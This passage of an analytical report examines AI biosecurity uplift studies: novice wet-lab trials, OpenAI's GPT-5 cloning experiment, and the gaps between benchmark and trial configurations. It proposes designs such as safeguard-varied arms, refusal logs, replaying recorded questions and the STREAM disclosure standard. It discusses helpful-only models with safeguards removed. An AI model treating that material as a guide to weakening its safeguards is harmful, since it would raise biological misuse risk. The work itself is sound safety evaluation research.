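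In the December 2025 report, AISI said it hoped to publish more of its laboratory findings. The posts listed on its website by late October 2026 include no newer laboratory study with human participants. Its recent biology work tests software instead. For example, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can recreate specialist biological models from limited public information.

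### OpenAI's cloning experiment with GPT-5

In December 2025, the same month as the Los Alamos and AISI results, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had improved a cloning procedure. From the same amount of DNA, scientists obtained 79 times as many correct clones as with the standard procedure. This appears to conflict with the Active Site trial, in which novices with models did slightly worse at cloning than the internet group.

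The work was divided differently in OpenAI's experiment with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, described in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). The experiment used a harmless subject. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the step that joins pieces of DNA. Scientists carried them out, measured the results and put the best ones into the next prompt, for a total of 44 reactions. This loop of fixed prompts and laboratory data was the scaffold, and people gave the model no scientific guidance.

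The loop accounts for only a small part of the headline figure, a 2.6-fold improvement in joining the DNA. Most of the gain came from a change to the step that puts the DNA into bacteria. GPT-5 separately proposed 13 changes to that step, in a single round without feedback, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. The scientists identified it by testing all 13, and a novice with the same list would have had to run the same tests competently.

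Each reaction in the first screening was measured only once, and several of the best performers did less well when the scientists repeated them. OpenAI based its final figures on three independent repeats.

No group of people attempted the same problem without GPT-5, so this was not an uplift trial. Scientists without a model might also have found improvements over five rounds. Unlike *U*, which compares two groups of people, the figure of 79 compares two procedures. The experiment is closer to a benchmark in which skilled laboratory staff serve as one of the model's tools. OpenAI does not report whether GPT-5 could also search the web or run code, or which safeguards were active.

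Robots may eventually take over some of the staff's work. In a small test, a robot carried out the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early variations. The variation gave a 2.13-fold improvement, close to the 2.39-fold that people measured, but the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a more automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and coordinate the instruments. But people built it, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and its developers did not test how much it would help a novice.

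### What chat trials and agent benchmarks each leave untested

The studies differ in who did the physical work as much as in what the model could use:

| Study | Who did the bench work | Tools and interface | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench laboratory check | A robot, with a human assistant | Photographs and error messages from the assistant | Not stated |
| Los Alamos pilot | Novices | Text chat with deep research | Not stated |
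| AISI protocol writing | Nobody; the task was written | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI laboratory studies | Novices | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI cloning experiment | Scientists, and a robot in one test | Fixed prompts and laboratory results; other tools not stated | Not stated |

A chat-based trial does not test what a novice could do with an agent that works directly on files. In the Active Site trial, participants had to choose pieces of DNA, and the right choice could be worked out from the sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to choose correctly if they had enough context, but participants had to supply it. Someone who described the pieces in words, or pasted in only a few of the sequences, could have received bad advice from a capable model. In ABC-Bench's fragment task, the agent can open a file that contains the sequence and run code to check its design. A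 high score on that task and a weak trial result could both be accurate, because only the trial relied on the novice to supply the sequences.

Benchmarks often leave out the help a model can give after something goes wrong. Suppose a model's code works on the first attempt half the time, and the model can fix 90% of failures once it sees an error message. The model would score 50% on a benchmark that allows one submission and no feedback. A user who returned every error message would end up with working code 95% of the time. If only half the failures produced a message, the figure would be 72.5%.

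Laboratory mistakes often show no sign when they happen. In the Los Alamos pilot, participants generally had to wait overnight to see whether bacteria had grown, and an empty dish does not show which step failed. Asking a model follow-up questions is therefore likely to help less in the laboratory than in programming, unless the user can work out what to report. The scientists in OpenAI's experiment gave GPT-5 measurements it could use, which a novice might not be able to do.

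Some benchmarks now include part of this exchange. AISI has a question set that pairs photographs with queries a novice might send, and models first outscored experts on it in mid-2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may be clearer than those from everyday work. But in a benchmark the evaluator supplies a relevant image, while a novice has to realise that a photograph would help, and many participants in the Active Site trial never sent one.

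## The cases compared, and designs that separate the causes

The table compares the systems used in the main trials that had a group without a model. The last column shows whether the benchmark or the trial had the stronger system. A direct comparison makes people look worse at using models than they were if the benchmark had the stronger system, and better if the trial did.

| Trial | Model variant | Safeguards | Tools | Snapshot | Benchmark comparison | Stronger system |
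|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed models | On | Custom chat; others not reported | Summer 2023; versions not reported | None possible without names | Unknown |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (experts) | Research version | No refusals | No browsing or data analysis | Not reported | Public GPT-4 scores | Trial |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (students) | Standard version | On | No browsing or data analysis | Equivalent to gpt-4-0613 | Public GPT-4 scores | Neither, if the snapshots match |
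| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Normal and helpful-only | Differed by group | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 planning | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Removed | Research tool, extended thinking | Earlier than release for Sonnet 4 | Long virology tasks | Benchmark for Sonnet 4; unclear for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocols | Helpful-only | Removed | Search and research tools | Earlier than release | VCT, long virology tasks | Benchmark, slightly |
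| Amazon (Gupta and colleagues) | Unnamed model | Not reported | Not reported | Pre-release | None published | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several public models | Refusal training probably on; classifiers not reported | Deep Research | Mid-2025; Opus 4 added | The same questions | Trial |
| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | Models from three companies | Classifiers off; refusal training probably on | Web, image upload | June 2025; two models added | ProtocolQA, VCT, Cloning Scenarios | Trial, slightly |
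| Los Alamos pilot | ChatGPT o1 | Not reported | Deep research | Outdated by publication | Scores of later models | Benchmark |
| AISI, protocol writing | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | AISI's own question sets | Unknown |

The trial system was stronger in some cases and the benchmark system in others, so no standard correction would make trial results comparable with benchmark scores. Outsiders can't tell which system was stronger in four rows, including Amazon's study, which is the largest, and AISI's, which has the highest odds ratio.

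Only about 65 people in these trials used models without refusals: OpenAI's 25 experts, one group in the Claude 3 trial, and the participants in Anthropic's Claude 4 and Mythos Preview trials. The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues were larger, but their participants probably had models with refusal training. No trial of a useful size has randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without its safeguards.

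### Running the benchmark on the trial's system

The easiest remedy is to run the benchmark on the same system that trial participants use, with the same model snapshot, filters, system prompt and tools. This isolates the effect of configuration, and any remaining shortfall in the trial is the transfer gap.

Ten runs of VCT's 322 questions need only 3,220 answers and no participants. Testing the same system that participants use is harder. Participants may use a chat site while evaluators send questions through a programming interface, where the filters and system prompt can differ. A provider might also restrict an account that suddenly sends hundreds of virology questions, so organisers should get the provider's agreement beforehand.

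Repeating the benchmark during a trial can also reveal changes that the provider didn't announce. The questions stay the same, so the only noise is variation between runs, which SecureBio put at 0.3 points for ten runs of VCT. A shift of two points between the first week and the last would suggest such a change. But a written benchmark can miss changes in how a model handles conversations, where refusals are often more common.

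### Adding a group with different safeguards

Benchmark scores can't show how refusals affect people's results. To measure this, organisers could randomly assign participants to use the internet alone, a model with its usual safeguards, or the same model with fewer safeguards. The difference in results between the two model groups is the effect of the safeguards.

Testing a model with and without its classifiers isolates their effect. Comparing it with a helpful-only version is less precise, because that version's training also differs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Participants given a helpful-only version could therefore do worse for reasons unrelated to refusals.

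Organisers can use aliases to hide which version each participant has, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model. In an ordinary uplift trial, participants always know whether they have a model, and Paskov and colleagues report concerns that participants' expectations may affect the results. Aliases reduce this problem, although frequent refusals would soon show participants which version they had.

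A trial with four groups could test each combination of two safeguard settings and two tool settings. Every participant would contribute to both comparisons, so measuring the two average effects would take no more participants than measuring one. But tools and refusals interact, and detecting an interaction as large as either average effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect.

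### How many people a comparison needs

For a two-sided test, organisers can estimate the number of people per group, *n*, from the two success rates they want to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that 30% of people succeed with the filtered model and 40% with the unfiltered one:

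*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

The comparison therefore takes about 350 people per group, or 700 in total, and a third group with only the internet would bring the total to about 1,050. Hong and colleagues planned for only about 75 per group because they expected a much larger difference and used a one-sided test. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% versus 35%, would take nearly 1,400 people per group. When success is rare, even a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 430 per group to detect.

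The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the costs are fixed, according to an article for METR by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors.

Graded scores reduce the number of people needed. If the unfiltered model raised scores by half a standard deviation, about 63 people per group would be enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Scores for each stage would show where safeguards had an effect, though a higher planning score would not necessarily mean that more people would finish the work.

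The Los Alamos paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends detailed description instead. Description is a good way to find out where people get stuck, and the pilot discovered its interface problems this way. But it can't establish whether a difference between two small groups came from the model or from chance.

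*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial by Reflection in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with a pre-launch version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. However, 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The design can't fully support that conclusion because no group worked without a model. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able or found a way of using Kimi K3 that others could learn. Reading that person's conversation could help decide between these explanations, so description and statistics are more useful together than alone.

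### Logging every refusal

A log of refusals costs much less than an extra group. It should record when each refusal happened, which model was involved, which layer was responsible and what the participant did next. Organisers could then tell whether a refusal delayed someone by a minute or a week.

Recording which safeguard layer intervened prevents researchers from attributing a result to the wrong safeguard. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, two of six configurations passed a test of selective intervention, but both passed because of refusals by the same Claude Opus model, not because of the added filters.

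Researchers can use a log to count how often participants met refusals, but not to measure how much the refusals harmed their results. The most capable participants may reach the sensitive steps sooner and so meet more refusals, in which case refusals would correlate with success even if they harmed results.

Reading the records would take the most work. Participants with models in Hong and colleagues' trial each sent 23 prompts a day, which comes to more than 60,000 over the trial. Software would have to sort these first, and people would then have to check samples of both the refusals it found and the answers it passed. Organisers also have to secure access to the records in advance.

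### Putting recorded questions to other models

Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' problems from one cloning step to compare 2025 models with newer ones. Evaluators can use the same approach to compare any two versions. They send a participant's message, with the preceding conversation, to the original snapshot, a helpful-only version and a newer release. Experts then grade the answers without knowing which model produced them.

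Because the wording is identical, differences between the answers come from the model or from chance. Sending each message to the original snapshot several times shows how much of the difference could be due to chance. Evaluators can also have an expert rewrite the questions, then give both versions to the same model. This isolates the part of the transfer gap caused by poorly written questions.

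The method works for only one reply at a time. If a newer model gives a better answer, the participant would probably have asked something different next, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. The method also cannot show whether the participant would have understood the better answer or carried it out correctly.

Grading is the main expense. If two experts each spend ten minutes on every answer, grading five versions' answers to 200 questions would take about 330 hours of expert time. Each later version would add about 67 hours, far less than a new trial would take. Participants must agree to this use of their conversations, and the original snapshot must still be available.

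### Handling new releases during a trial

Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggest that changing models are a distinctive problem for uplift research. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 of the 53 researchers they had approached and discussed 16 studies, six of them about biology. They identified nine kinds of difficulty and rated only one, a system that changes during the study, as native to language models.

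The ratings are Paskov and colleagues' own judgment, and two of the study's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about how developers handle the problem internally. The distinction is still sensible, because a drug company can't remotely change the pills partway through a trial.

The simplest remedy is to keep the list of models the same throughout a study. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee an unchanged version for the length of a study, label every version and configuration, and offer secure access to older snapshots. A fixed list rules out new releases as a cause of changes in the results, but the models may be out of date when the results appear.

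Organisers who add new models can instead analyse the results by release date, though this can't fully separate the effect of a new model from the effect of practice. The internet group shows how much people improve with laboratory practice, but not how much they improve at using models.

Staggered access would separate these causes. Organisers could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of the participants immediately and to the others two weeks later. During those two weeks, the halves would differ only in the models available. The comparison would cover only part of the trial, with half as many people on each side, so it could detect only large effects. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests researchers could also use companies' phased releases, which might provide larger comparisons at little extra cost.

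### Limits on giving people models without refusals

The clearest test of safeguards would give novices a helpful-only model and a dangerous task, but organisers can't responsibly run it. Participants might keep what they learned, and every additional user makes it more likely that access to the model will leak.

Hong and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using harmless materials. An ethics board approved their study, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication. McCaslin and colleagues recommend both ethics review and an expert advisory board.

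But harmless tasks trigger few refusals, so they reveal little about how well safeguards work. Harmless tasks close to dangerous subjects would trigger more and would show how people respond to refusals, though mainly to mistaken ones.

Organisers can also give access only to vetted people, as OpenAI did with its experts. This makes the participants less like the people whose misuse the trial is meant to study. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company's own employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know far more about the subject.

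Using recorded questions avoids some of these problems. Participants use the public product, and only vetted graders see the helpful-only model's answers to the recorded questions. This design can show what information the safeguards withheld, but not what novices would have done with it.

### What developers disclose about their tests

None of these designs helps readers if developers don't report which systems they tested. McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard, STREAM, for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Four of them bear directly on the test configuration:

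| Subject | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluator tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and if not, how their abilities probably differ |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling, tools, scaffolds and limits on computing resources |
| Other conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the evaluator did not test them |

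*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation.

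The comparison also shows that the version of a test can affect whether one model appears better than another. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 an early version of VCT with one right answer per question, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio used its recommended format, in which a model must find every right answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

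The three reports came out before the standard, so their scores reflect what developers chose to disclose without it, and practice may have changed since. All three assessors helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably have scored some items differently.

STREAM measures disclosure rather than the quality of a test, so a developer could get full marks for reporting a benchmark run on a helpful-only model and still compare the result with a trial of a filtered product. The current version doesn't score uplift trials. In separate guidance on trials, McCaslin and colleagues ask organisers to state which models participants had, whether safeguards were on and what extra tools were available. Scoring benchmarks and trials on the same criteria would make mismatches between them much easier to see.

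When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's confirmation. This would protect sensitive material, but outside researchers still couldn't reproduce the configuration.

### Whether models change too fast for matching to matter

One possible objection is that matching configurations is pointless because the models will be obsolete by the time the results are published. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its paper appeared in February 2026. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model takes little effort, but rerunning a trial requires new participants. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees adds that people also change within six months as they become more familiar with language models.

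In his article for METR, Righetti proposes dividing the work. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every model, and separate teams would run trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. He argues that this is affordable. He estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, more than the Active Site trial, and VCT about $0.4 million, and models often overtake experts on a new benchmark within months. Finding skilled staff is the greater difficulty, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

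The proposal works only if developers can act on a late result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded, such as Beam. Righetti accepts this limit, and says the proposal also fails if the risk between trials is intolerably high. He suggests a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people as new models come out, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence.

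Righetti also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if everyone can use all the models, but the trial then produces one result for all of them combined. Estimating each model's effect separately requires a separate group for each model, with the numbers calculated above. Two trials a year would therefore provide few data points for checking benchmarks, and a mismatch in configuration would make each one less useful.

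Models change quickly, so an old uplift ratio may not apply to current ones. This makes careful matching more important, because a trial that nobody can repeat is useful later only if others know what it tested. If organisers record the configuration, the questions and the benchmark score of the exact system, evaluators can put the same questions to later models and see which errors have disappeared. Without those records, they can't tell whether a later trial found more uplift because the models improved, the safeguards changed or people learned to use the models better.

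Including the same open-weight model in every trial would help with the problem of changing users, which records alone don't solve. The model's weights can't change, and no provider can withdraw it. If novices using it had a larger advantage over people with only the internet in 2027 than in 2026, on the same tasks, the improvement would have to come from the participants or the way they used the model. Each trial would then need another group of several hundred people, using a model that may be well behind the best available.
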